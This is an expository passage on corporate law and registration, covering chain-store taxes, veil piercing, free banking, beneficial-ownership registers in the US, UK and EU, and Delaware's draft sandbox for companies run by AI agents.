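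He then described the harm he thought a state might want to prevent. Two hundred corporations controlled about a quarter of the nation's wealth, and a few hundred people dominated those corporations. Five of the companies challenging the Florida law were among the two hundred. Together they ran 19,718 shops, and one of them ran nearly 16,000. He thought citizens might reasonably believe that such chains turned independent tradesmen into clerks and drained small towns. He called these corporations a "Frankenstein monster" that the states had created through their own laws.

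Brandeis was trying to revive control over incorporation as a way to limit the size of companies. If incorporation is a privilege, a legislature can set conditions on it even after it has stopped choosing who gets it. Evans (1933), a federal appeals judge, wrote to him that the opinion would be "epochal". But even on Brandeis's own argument, the power covered only local trade, because a state could not charge a company for the right to trade across state lines. Florida could not have charged a manufacturer for its size if it only shipped goods into the state from Ohio.

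The Florida fees were also too low to do what Brandeis described. By his figures, a chain of 100 shops spread across the state paid an average of $33.65 a shop, while an independent paid $5. Around 1930, the average shop in the A&P grocery chain took in more than $60,000 a year. County and city licences and a small tax on stock added to the cost, but no chain would have left Florida over such small sums.

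Later taxes were harsher. Louisiana based its rate on the number of shops a chain had nationwide, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1937. By then, Time reported, 19 states had graduated taxes on chains, and chains had nearly a quarter of the retail trade. The number of states with such taxes peaked at 26, according to The Counter's *The wild story of how America almost banned chain grocery stores*. The final report of the Federal Trade Commission's study of chains (1934) includes a list of these taxes.

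Chain-store taxes were popular, but public feeling about large companies was mixed. In a 1937 Gallup poll, 56 per cent of Americans wanted chain stores to pay special taxes in their state, while 65 per cent thought big businesses were good for the country. California's voters had rejected a chain-store tax the year before. Representative Wright Patman's federal version would have cost the largest chains many times their profits, and it failed after A&P campaigned hard against it.

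The state taxes may have sped up the shift to supermarkets, which was bad for small shopkeepers. A tax on the number of shops costs a company less if it has a few large shops instead of many small ones. A&P closed more than half its shops between 1936 and 1941, replaced many with supermarkets and sold more than before. It would probably have built supermarkets anyway, since its competitors were building them. But the taxes gave it no reason to keep small shops open and did not limit its sales.

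### Making the owners pay

The Ohio judges had looked past Standard Oil's separate legal personality to find out who was really acting. Courts sometimes do the same to decide who should pay a company's debts. If a company can't pay, a creditor can ask a judge to "pierce the corporate veil", which means to disregard limited liability and hold the owner personally responsible. In most American states the creditor must show that the owner treated the company as an extension of himself, for example by mixing its money with his own, and that treating the two as legally separate would result in fraud or injustice.

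The test is vague, and an owner can often pass it by keeping proper records. A New York taxi owner named Carlton held ten corporations, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. When one cab badly injured a pedestrian, the victim claimed that all ten were one business and that Carlton should pay. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court held that dividing a business among many small corporations, with little money in each, was not enough to make the owner liable. The victim had to show that Carlton was running the business as his own, without regard to the corporations.

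Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil: An Empirical Study* (1991) was the first large count of such cases. Thompson searched a legal database for decisions up to 1985, found about 1,600, and recorded who the owners were, the kind of claim the creditor had and the judge's reasons. Courts pierced the veil in about 40 per cent of them, but never against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. The rate was about 50 per cent for companies with one shareholder and 35 per cent for private companies with more than three.

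Judges pierced the corporate veil, making owners liable for their company's debts, in about 42 per cent of contract cases and 31 per cent of cases about accidents and other wrongs. This surprised scholars, who had expected courts to do more for accident victims because a supplier can check a company's finances or ask for a guarantee before dealing with it and a pedestrian cannot. The difference may come from lies told during negotiations, since judges pierced the veil in about nine out of ten cases where they found that the owner had misled the creditor. Peter Oh later studied a larger set of cases and found a somewhat higher overall rate, a little under half, with almost no gap between the two kinds of claim.

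Neither figure measures the chance that the owner of a failed company will have to pay, because the counts cover only disputes that ended in a written decision. They leave out creditors who settled, lost early without a published opinion or never sued because the owner had no money either. Veil piercing mostly threatens careless or dishonest owners of small companies. It offers little protection to someone injured by a properly run but underfunded company.

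### Banks

As with manufacturing, states opened banking to anyone who met set conditions. Michigan did so in 1837, and New York followed a year later, ending the Albany Regency's trade in charters. By 1860 about eighteen states had such "free banking" laws. At the time, banks issued their own notes, which people used as money, and a free bank usually had to deposit bonds with a state official as security. If the bank refused to exchange a note for coin, the official sold the bonds to repay the holders.

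The Michigan experiment gave free banking a bad reputation. Its law accepted mortgages on land as security, and more than forty banks opened in little over a year. Inspectors found that banks were passing the same coins from one to the next ahead of their visits, and that some kegs held nails under a layer of silver. Nearly all the banks had closed by the end of 1839. People called such banks "wildcats", supposedly because their offices were so remote that only wildcats lived nearby and nobody could find the banks to redeem a note. For more than a century historians treated them as typical of free banking.

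Economists began to doubt this in the 1970s. Hugh Rockoff argued that wildcat banking was a problem only in a few states, whose laws valued bonds at more than their market price. A banker there could buy a bond for $80, issue $100 in notes against it and disappear. In 1983 Arthur Rolnick and Warren Weber published the histories of all the free banks they could trace in four states:

| State | Free banks | Closed | Closed without repaying notes in full |
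|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 449 | 160 | 34 |
| Wisconsin | 140 | 79 | 37 |
| Indiana | 104 | 89 | 24 |
| Minnesota | 16 | 11 | 9 |

Nearly half the banks closed, but only 104 of the 709, about 15 per cent, did not repay noteholders in full. Many of the failures came when the price of state bonds fell, as in Wisconsin when Southern states seceded and their bonds collapsed. These failures reflect bad luck or bad regulation more than fraud, since banks held what the law required. Free banks were still riskier than those with special charters, and Matthew Jaremski's later work with records of individual banks found that nearly a third of free banks failed. But the difference between New York and Minnesota shows that open entry could work tolerably well when the security behind the notes was good.

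Congress copied the New York model when it created a system of national banks in 1863 and 1864, and states kept chartering their own banks. The two systems competed for banks, as New Jersey and Delaware competed for companies, and in 1900 Congress halved the minimum capital for a national bank in a small town to $25,000. By 1921 the country had about 30,000 banks, many of them tiny. More than 5,000 failed during the 1920s, and about 9,000 suspended business between 1930 and 1933.

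Congress then created federal deposit insurance, and in the Banking Act of 1935 it told officials to consider a new bank's capital, management, likely earnings and the "convenience and needs" of the community. Officials could now refuse a group that met every fixed condition on the ground that the town already had enough banks. This was close to the old system of petitioning, except that an agency made the decision and had to consider a set list of factors.

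Banking was the only part of company law where officials kept their discretion over who could start a company. The government had promised to repay depositors, so it would lose money if it let a reckless bank open. Founders could not easily avoid federal review by getting a charter from a lenient state, because few customers would leave money in a bank without federal insurance. Existing banks also defended the system because it limited competition. Ordinary companies did not depend on any comparable benefit that they could get from only one source.

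From the mid-1940s to the mid-1970s, with these controls in place, fewer than ten banks failed in a typical year. Deposit insurance, limits on interest rates and steady economic growth were probably at least as important as the screening of founders. Screening also reduced competition, and Sam Peltzman estimated in 1965 that it had roughly halved the number of new banks. It did not keep out all the weak ones. Regulators approved more than 1,000 new banks between 2000 and 2008, and by 2015 about 13 per cent of them had failed, compared with about 5 per cent of small established banks.

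Very few banks have opened in the United States since the financial crisis. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, counted more than 2,000 new banks from 1990 to 2008 and only seven from 2009 to 2013. They estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three-quarters of the initial fall even without stricter regulation. Openings have recovered only slightly since then, with fewer than ten in each of 2023 and 2024. In December 2025 the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, said his office had received 14 applications that year, almost as many as in the previous four years together. Much of the business has moved to firms that need no bank charter, and nonbank lenders now make more than half of American home loans.

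## How many companies exist now, and do governments know who controls them?

In 2024, fewer than ten new banks opened in the United States, while founders formed 289,810 companies and similar entities in Delaware alone. Delaware did not ask who would own them. Most governments once did not ask either, but over the past twenty years many have tried to record each company's beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it, even if other names are on the register. Britain publishes the owners' names and now checks that they belong to real people. The European Union requires its members to show the names only to people with a good reason to look. The United States began collecting names in 2024 and announced in August 2026 that it would delete the records of Americans.

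### The counts

| | In existence | Formed in a year | Government fee | Time to form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (companies) | 5,516,377 (June 2026) | 815,277 (year to March 2026) | £100 online | Usually within a day |
| Delaware (all entities) | 2,287,728 (end of 2025) | 334,461 (2025) | A little over $100 | As little as 30 minutes, for an extra fee |
| United States (all entities) | No official count; probably over 32 million | Perhaps 5 million or fewer | $35 to $500, depending on the state | A day to several weeks |

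Britain has the best figures because one office, Companies House, registers every company. The latest total, from its *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026), works out to about one company for every thirteen residents. In 1987 the register held just under 1.1 million companies, and founders were adding about 118,000 a year, according to its *Companies register activities April 2024 to March 2025* (2025).

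Delaware has more than two legal entities for every resident. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* shows that 70 per cent of those formed in 2025 were limited liability companies, or LLCs, a newer form that protects owners from the company's debts and lets them write most of its internal rules by contract. Only 74,716 were corporations. Delaware formed about two and a half times as many entities in 2025 as in 2011, when the total was 133,297, according to the Delaware Department of State's *Secretary of State Releases 2011 Corporations Annual Report* (2012). American legislatures chartered 22,419 businesses by special act in the seventy years before the Civil War, and Delaware now forms that many entities in about twenty-five days.

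Delaware claims in its annual report that it forms entities faster than any other jurisdiction. *The Corporate Census* (Verstein, 2025) finds that Delaware is not among the top five states for incorporations. Both could be true if Delaware is counting formations per resident, since Florida, Texas and California have many times its population.

There is no official national count of U.S. companies. Each state keeps its own records, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Census of Corporations* (2025) notes that states are sometimes slow or reluctant to share them. Verstein's database has about 100 million formations since the country's founding, but many of those companies closed long ago. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the U.S. Treasury that collects information on money laundering, provided a better guide to how many exist today. While preparing to collect owners'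 names, it estimated that 32.6 million companies would have to report in 2024. That estimate left out the larger and more closely regulated companies, which Congress had exempted.

Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance services to businesses, estimates that 5.48 million companies were formed in the United States in 2025. This is probably too high. Its total since 2020, nearly 31 million, roughly matches the Census Bureau's count of applications for employer identification numbers, which businesses use to file taxes. Many of the applicants are self-employed people who have not formed a company.

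### How many of them do anything

These totals include dormant companies, subsidiaries and shell companies as well as operating firms. Some companies are dormant because the owner registered a name and never used it, or stopped trading without closing the company. Shell companies have no staff or business of their own and exist to hold something, such as a ship, a building or a bank account. Most reasons for having one are ordinary. For example, a family might use one to hold a house, or two firms might set one up for a joint project.

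British statistics allow a rough estimate of how many companies are in business. The register held about 5.48 million companies at the end of March 2026, and Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK, January to March 2026* shows that 4,930,634 of them were not closing down. The Office for National Statistics, which counts businesses from tax records, found about 2.9 million active in 2025, including sole traders and partnerships, according to ABC Money's *UK business births rise to 326,000 as deaths fall to 271,000* (2026). So at least two million British companies do not appear in the tax data as active businesses in their own right.

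Some of the companies missing from the business count are active. The tax records leave out a company that has no employees and sells too little to register for VAT, and statisticians can count several companies in one group as a single business. A similar gap appears in the yearly figures. Founders formed 815,277 companies in the year to March 2026, while only 326,000 new businesses of any kind entered the tax records in 2025.

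Most companies also close without going through formal insolvency. Ingham (2026), in *UK company dissolutions reach 787,120 as Crown collects £129m*, reports that the number dissolved in the year to March was the highest in a series going back to 1939. Only 28,616 companies went through formal insolvency in 2025. Between April and September 2026, the registrar struck off nearly half of the companies that closed, typically because they had stopped sending in their accounts or annual statements. Whatever a dissolved company still owns goes to the Crown, which handled 100,668 company cases worth less than £300 each in 2025–26.

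Delaware's register also turns over quickly. It grew by about 130,000 entities in 2025, so roughly 204,000 must have left as new ones joined. Keeping an unused company costs more there than in Britain because Delaware charges each entity a yearly tax (about $300 for an LLC). The state eventually cancels entities that do not pay. Taxes on business entities brought in about $1.85 billion of the Division's $2.05 billion in revenue in the 2025 financial year.

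These counts are a poor guide to who has economic power. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are Delaware companies, but they make up only about 340 of the 2.3 million entities on the state's register. In Britain, about one active business in ten has ten or more employees. Most large businesses also consist of more than one company. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, it had nearly 3,000 legal entities in some fifty countries.

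In 2011 Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston traced the shareholders of 43,060 multinational companies and estimated that 737 of them held 80 per cent of the control over those companies' combined value. Many of the 737 were banks and fund managers that held shares for clients and did not act together, so the estimate probably overstates how concentrated control is. But an owner can put a thousand companies under one parent, so the number of companies can rise without control spreading more widely.

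### Buying a company by email

Until the 2010s there was little systematic evidence on how hard it was to buy a company anonymously. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, had recommended since 2003 that countries make sure their authorities could find out who owned a company. Many countries put that duty on company service providers, the firms that register companies for clients.

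The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether the providers complied, in an experiment described in a 2012 working paper and a 2014 book, *Global Shell Games*. They sent about 7,400 emails under invented names to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. They posed as consultants who wanted to form a company, pay less tax and keep the matter confidential, and asked what documents the provider would need. Under the FATF standard, the provider should have asked for a certified copy of a passport or similar document.

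The baseline email came from a consultant in a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The researchers varied the wording at random so that they could measure how it affected the replies. Some emails mentioned the FATF rules. Some offered to pay extra for confidentiality. In others the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. In the most alarming version he came from a country that providers might associate with terrorism, such as Yemen, and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia.

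In 48 per cent of replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, including 22 per cent in which they did not ask for any at all. Mentioning the rules made providers no more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. The supposed terrorist financier got fewer replies than the others, but some providers were still willing to help him.

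Providers in tax havens were much stricter than those in rich countries. The Cayman Islands and Jersey had been under international pressure for years and licensed their providers. American providers were among the least strict, and only about ten of some 1,700 asked for notarised documents. Most were not breaking the law, because the United States had not applied the standard to them.

The researchers never bought a company, so the experiment measures only what providers asked for by email, and some might have asked for a passport before taking payment. The percentages leave out providers who ignored a suspicious message, who may have been cautious or just busy. A money launderer also has limited use for a company without a bank account, and banks do their own identity checks. But refusals from half the providers would hardly have hindered a customer who could send a hundred emails.

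The best evidence on how criminals use such companies comes from *The Puppet Masters*, a 2011 study for a joint programme of the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Its researchers, who included Sharman, collected 213 cases of large-scale corruption between 1980 and 2010. In 150 of them, involving more than $50 billion in total, someone had used at least one company, trust or similar entity to hide who owned the money. Ordinary companies were the most common choice. Of the 817 entities the researchers identified, more came from the United States than from anywhere else, followed by the British Virgin Islands.

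These were cases that investigators had already uncovered, so they cannot show how much corruption depends on hidden ownership. Nor can they show how many shell companies are crooked, since 817 entities over thirty years are few beside the millions that founders register. The study is more useful for what investigators found at company registries, most of which simply filed whatever a founder sent in. Few recorded the human owner.

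### America's register and its reversal

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021. Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* describes its purpose as stopping people from using anonymous shell companies for money laundering, terrorist financing and tax fraud. The act required most companies with twenty or fewer employees to give FinCEN the name, birth date, address, and passport or driving licence number of everyone who owned at least a quarter of the company or had substantial control over it. Police and some regulators could see the database, as could banks with the customer's consent, but the public could not. Reporting began in January 2024, and companies that already existed had until the end of the year to report.

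Small business groups sued to block the act. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled that Congress had exceeded its powers, because forming a company under state law was not in itself interstate commerce. That December a judge in Texas blocked the act nationwide. The Supreme Court lifted the Texas order in January 2025, and at the end of that year a federal appeals court reversed the Alabama ruling and upheld the act.

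By then the Treasury had dropped most of the requirement. An interim rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), exempted all companies formed in the United States, and the number FinCEN expected to report fell from over 32 million to roughly 12,000. On 11 August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent. The Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says that FinCEN will also delete the information it has collected about Americans, and that the change removes a burden from millions of law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security".

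Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. This rule does little to catch foreigners who want to hide money there, because they can form a Delaware LLC, which counts as an American company and doesn't have to report its owners.

The attorneys general of twenty states and the District of Columbia asked a federal court in Oregon on 27 October 2026 to cancel both rules and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. Congress had let the Treasury exempt types of company if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to investigators. The states argue that FinCEN has used this power to exempt nearly everyone the act was meant to cover. The dispute over deletion is the most urgent part of the case, because if the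 states win after the records are gone, companies will have to file again and investigators will have lost whatever was in the originals.

American officials have some information about who controls companies even without the database. Anyone applying for an employer identification number has to name a "responsible party", and banks have to identify the main owners of companies that open accounts. But these records are scattered. Investigators have to know which bank to ask, and they often need a subpoena to get the records.

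### Britain's register before and after the checks

The parliamentary committee behind the 1844 act rejected the idea of an official who would vet new companies. Companies House followed much the same principle for the next 180 years and had almost no power to question what founders sent in.

In 2016 Britain became one of the first countries to make companies name their beneficial owners on a public register. The law calls them "people with significant control" and generally means anyone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Nobody checked the entries before they went on the register. In 2018 Global Witness, a campaign group, found nearly 4,000 owners listed as under two years old, and five people who together controlled more than 6,000 companies.

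That same year a court convicted the businessman Kevin Brewer of filing false information, the first such conviction. He had registered companies with politicians as directors, including the minister responsible for Companies House, and said he did it to show that nobody was checking. He had to pay about £12,000 in fines and costs, and the government presented the case as proof that it took false filing seriously.

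Parliament gave up the old principle in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since March 2024 the registrar has been able to query, reject and remove filings. Since 18 November 2025 directors have had to prove their identity before their company can be formed, through a free government website or an authorised firm such as an accountant. The company's owners must do so within fourteen days of its formation. Existing directors had to prove their identity when their company's next annual statement was due, which spread the change over a year.

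Companies House published the first year's results on 18 November 2026 in *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), which put compliance at about 90 per cent of live companies. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) gives the exact share as 88.1 per cent, with another 11.4 per cent at some stage of enforcement, from a reminder to prosecution. The registrar had verified 12.18 million appointments (one person can hold several), or 83 per cent of those on the register, leaving about 2.5 million unverified. The process led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal details. The registrar said that better detection had stopped more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations.

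The punishments so far have been light. Courts have convicted 131 people or companies of failing to file annual statements in cases where an unverified identity made the offence worse, and have fined them a total of £32,745, about £250 each. In September 2026 three directors became the first to be convicted under the identity rules themselves, with fines of between £80 and £307. Gateley Legal's *Directors Prosecuted For Failing To Verify Their Identity* (2026) explains that two of them ran the same property company. One had signed its accounts while unverified, and the other, who was verified, had not stopped her.

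A stronger incentive is that a company cannot file its annual statement until all its directors have verified their identities, and the registrar can strike off a company that stops filing. An owner who wants to keep the company will comply, but a fraudster who needs it for only three months may not mind losing it. Checking identities at formation matters more against fraudsters, because it happens before they have a company to use.

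### Europe after the court ruling

A 2015 European Union directive required member states to pass laws setting up registers of company owners. The registers were open to authorities, banks and anyone who could show a legitimate interest. A 2018 amendment, passed after the Panama Papers leak exposed the owners of thousands of offshore companies, opened them to everyone.

The owner of a property company in Luxembourg objected that publication would expose him and his family to fraud, blackmail and kidnapping. The case went to the European Court of Justice, which struck down public access on 22 November 2022. The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify serious intrusions on privacy, but held that public access went further than necessary because anyone could look up an owner for any reason, copy the data and pass it on. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate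 interest" was too hard to define. The court replied that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access, and that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering plainly had such an interest.

Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public the same day, and several other countries followed, although Latvia kept its register open. Many journalists lost access for a while. A 2024 directive restored a narrower right of access for people with a legitimate interest. Registers must treat certain groups as having one, including journalists, campaigners and academics who work on financial crime, and anyone about to do business with the company. Countries had until July 2026 to put this into their own law. By July 2027 they must also let registers check what companies report, if necessary by visiting the companies' offices.

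### What a register achieves

A register that nobody checks may still deter some criminals, even though they can lie on it, but the evidence is mixed. In 2017 Britain extended its ownership rule to Scottish limited partnerships, which had been used in several money-laundering cases, including the theft of about $1 billion from three Moldovan banks. Global Witness found that new registrations fell by about 80 per cent from their peak at the end of 2015, although nobody was verifying the names. Some of the fall may have come before the rule, and some of the demand seems to have moved to similar partnerships in Northern Ireland and Ireland. But a false entry is a crime and leaves a record, and some customers evidently preferred a type of partnership that did not require them to name its owners.

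American house sales provide a closer test. In 2016 FinCEN began requiring insurers to report the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage, at first only in Manhattan and the Miami area. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala found that such purchases by companies then fell by about 70 per cent. Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi later studied the programme as it spread to more cities and found no clear effect. They suggested that buyers had little to fear because nobody was checking the reports or enforcing the rule. If both studies are right, people may have reacted to the announcement and then learned that the rule was not being enforced. Or one of the studies may be wrong.

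Identity checks stop people from inventing a director or using a stranger's name, which had been common in Britain, but they do not show that the person named really controls the company. A criminal can pay a student or a retired neighbour to pass the check and sign whatever arrives, and the register will show a real human with no power over the business. Investigators can at least question that person, which they could not do when the listed owner was a baby. Any register of AI-run entities would have the same weakness if it relied on a named human.

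Opponents of these laws object to their cost as well as the loss of privacy. FinCEN estimated that American companies would spend about $22 billion on reporting in the first year, or around $85 for a company with a simple structure. That is a small sum, but tens of millions of honest owners would have paid it to expose far fewer criminals, and many risked heavy penalties for missing a form they had never heard of. Britain's government estimates that verifying every identity on its register is worth £210 million to £400 million a year. That estimate depends on the value of better information to the register's users, which is hard to measure.

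The British experience suggests that modest fees deter few founders. Incorporations fell by 10 per cent in the year after May 2024, when the online fee rose from £12 to £50, but they had been unusually high the year before. The fee doubled to £100 in February 2026, less than three months after the identity checks began, yet founders formed 204,612 companies between January and March, 11 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Lancashire Business View's *New business barometer shows surge in UK software and AI company formation* reports that formations fell in fourteen sectors in February, while those of software companies rose by almost 11 per cent.

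The privacy objection is strongest against publication, because an owner has a better reason to keep his name from kidnappers than from the tax office. Governments can check names without publishing them, and Britain published unchecked names for more than nine years. The American database was closed to the public, so the argument the European court accepted would have had much less force against it. But publication lets outsiders find what officials miss. In 2021 reporters led by the French newspaper *Le Monde* copied Luxembourg's register while it was still public and found companies linked to the Italian mafia. Under the 2024 directive, reporters working on a similar investigation would first have to apply for access.

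## How would AI agents get legal standing under existing company law and new proposals?

The human named on a company register may have no real power over the company. Since 2014 a few legal scholars have argued that in some American states software could control a company that has no human owner. Delaware officials have drafted a bill that would let AI agents manage companies openly, but only in cases that a committee has approved. Three academics have proposed something closer to general incorporation, in which human owners could register companies for AI agents to run. A few states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person.

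### Can software already run a company?

In April 2026 an AI agent called Luna started running Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The experiment needed no new law, because an agent can make decisions for a business that a person or an ordinary company owns. If Luna failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would sue the owner.

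It is less clear whether a company can be run by software and have no owner. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a way to set one up. Someone forms an LLC as its only member (the legal term for an LLC's owner). She signs an operating agreement, the contract that sets the company's internal rules, which requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. She then resigns her membership. The LLC stays on the state's register, so the program can act through a legal person even though no legislature has recognised the program as one.

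The plan depends on the LLC surviving her resignation. Under the uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves if it goes 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement could override this rule, and that two LLCs could each become the other's only member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who replied to him in 2018, did not think LLC law could give software legal personhood in this way. Legislators wrote these statutes with human owners in mind, and a judge might dissolve an ownerless company. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

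Corporations face a stricter rule. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be human, and British law requires at least one human director. A human director could still agree to approve whatever the software proposes. That would breach the director's duty to use independent judgment, but shareholders usually enforce this duty, and they might be the people who set up the arrangement.

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, accepted Bayern's reading of the law and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that criminals would be among the first to benefit, and that charter competition would make it virtually impossible for any government to stop companies controlled by software. States compete for filings, as New Jersey and Delaware did, so a state that banned such companies would lose fees while the companies carried on elsewhere. An owner could move a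 company's registration to another state quickly and cheaply. Most governments also did not know who controlled the companies on their registers, so they could not identify the ones run by software.

LoPucki's prediction has held up only in part. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law allowing LLCs to be managed by a program on a blockchain (a ledger shared between many computers), and several other states have since recognised similar organisations. The Treasury's retreat from ownership reporting in August 2026 also means the government knows less about who controls American companies. But there is no sign yet of the wave of ownerless companies he feared. This may be partly because banks still want to know who is opening an account.

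Daniel Gervais and John Nay read the law in much the same way in a 2023 paper in *Science* but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) summarises their argument that several states have no clear legal bar to a company that an AI agent runs by itself. The *Science* paper treated this as an opportunity, because a company can be sued. Nay is also the chief executive of Norm Ai, which encodes law and regulation into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

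### Getting into Delaware's sandbox

Delaware set up an AI Commission in 2024, and one of its subcommittees spent about a year working on rules for companies run by AI agents. The result is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June that would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), owned by a single member and managed by an AI agent. People could form AICs only in a "regulatory sandbox", a trial in which businesses operate under relaxed rules while officials monitor them.

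Forming an AIC would end with a filing, like forming an LLC, but officials would first have to approve the particular business, which makes the process much more like petitioning for a special charter. The applicant must already exist as an entity under Delaware law, and it must apply separately for each use of AI it wants to test. It must explain how the use would benefit the public, what risks it would create, and how it would shut the test down. It must also swear that it can switch the agent off.

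The Secretary of State would have ten business days to review an application and make a recommendation. A committee would then decide within 30 days of the filing. It could take another 30 on its own authority, or up to 60 if the applicant agrees. The ten voting members would be the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, two lawyers and two AI specialists picked by the governor, and two people picked by the Secretary. Delaware's governors appoint the Secretary and the Chief Justice with the state Senate's consent, so at least eight of the ten would owe their positions to a governor or the Secretary. Four legislators would attend without a vote. Six votes would be enough to admit a company. The Chief Justice is an odd choice, because disputes about AICs would go to the state's Court of Chancery and could reach the Supreme Court on appeal.

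Delaware's committee gets little guidance on whom to admit. It must decide whether the applicant understands what it is testing and has a good enough plan to monitor the test, end it and protect the applicant's business partners. It does not have to find that the public benefit is real or that it outweighs the risk. Rejected applicants cannot appeal to a court. In the 1850s, British companies complained that the Board of Trade followed no principle in granting limited liability, and the committee would be open to the same complaint.

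Many of the draft's other clauses have close equivalents in the charters and company laws of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

| Delaware draft | Earlier equivalent |
|---|---|
| Each approval covers one use of AI, and the applicant must state its public benefit | A turnpike or bridge charter covered one project of public use |
| An AIC has only the powers it needs for its stated purpose | The Hampden company could make cotton and woollen cloth, and do what that required |
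| The applicant must prove that the AIC will have enough capital | Investors had to take 500 shares before the governor could create the Lancaster turnpike company |
| A test can last at most 24 months | The Sheepscott proprietors could collect tolls for seventy years |
| An AIC cannot be the owner of another AIC | Corporations could not own shares in each other without a statute |
| An AIC pays the state $1,000 a year | The Charles River Bridge company paid Harvard £200 a year |
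| The legislature can change or repeal the law for existing AICs | Massachusetts reserved this power over all new charters from 1831 |

The purpose clause is likely to restrain AICs more than it does modern companies, most of which can do anything lawful. An owner could file an amendment to change the purpose, but officials could still close the AIC for going beyond its approved application. The committee may approve any purpose except banking. A reporter for the news site Spotlight Delaware asked John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the principal drafter, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough" and added that he did not think a company would do that in the real world.

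The ban on AICs owning each other is also easy to get around, because an AIC could own an ordinary LLC that is the member of a second AIC. This loophole matters little while a committee examines every application, but it would matter more if anyone could form an AIC by filing.

The clause most like the privileges in special charters lets the committee exempt a company from state laws, regulations and licences. The applicant lists the rules it wants to avoid, and the committee can waive any of them unless the agency in charge of that rule objects. Criminal and consumer protection laws always apply. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that he could not predict which rules companies would ask to avoid and that officials would find out from the applications. As under special charters, two companies in the same line of business could end up with different legal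 obligations because one had asked for more exemptions.

Special charters were at least public, so anyone could look up the Sheepscott proprietors' tolls and duties in the printed laws of Massachusetts. Under the draft, an AIC's name, owner and purpose would be public, but its application and its reports to the committee would not. The committee would have to publish a final report on the program, but would not have to list the exemptions it granted each company.

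The program would last 30 months, so only companies admitted in the first six months could use the full 24 months. The act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extended it.

### Who pays when an AIC causes harm?

An AIC could deal only with companies and other organisations. Before doing so, it would have to warn them that the state does not endorse the business and that the owner has a liability shield, and tell them when the test will end and where to complain. Individuals could not be customers, but an AIC could still harm them. For example, an agent running a delivery business for other firms could send a van into a pedestrian who had never heard of an AIC.

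The draft proposes rules for what an AI "knows" and "intends", because many legal claims depend on a defendant's state of mind. A court would presume that the agent knew anything it could work out from its training and abilities, and that it intended the consequences an ordinarily careful person would have foreseen. Large language models are trained on much of what people have published online, so a court would presume that an agent built on one knew a great deal, and an AIC might find it harder than an ordinary company to plead ignorance.

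The agent must make a signed record of every action, and the owner must keep all the records for at least two years after the test. Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee, has described further protections, including an attorney's review of the logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's review, describes limits built into the AI that it must check before acting. The June draft includes neither the attorney's review nor the built-in limits, so they may come from a later version or from plans for the rules that the committee would write.

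If an AIC cannot pay its debts, the owner does not normally owe them. An ordinary LLC already gives its owner most of this protection. The draft adds that creditors cannot hold the owner liable on the ground that the AIC was just his tool or agent, as long as the AIC had enough capital at the time. To meet that test, the AIC must have assets worth more than its debts plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and must hold at least that minimum in cash or safe short-term securities. The draft does not say how large the minimum should be. Even if the AIC has enough capital, the owner is liable if he used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allowed business that he knew or should have known was outside its purpose.

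The minimum capital requirement would in one way protect creditors better than the ordinary rules. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, dividing a taxi business among companies with almost no money was not enough to make the owner personally liable, whereas an AIC without its minimum capital would lose the extra protection. But if the minimum were low, creditors would face the same problem as in *Walkovszky*, because Carlton's companies did carry the insurance the law required.

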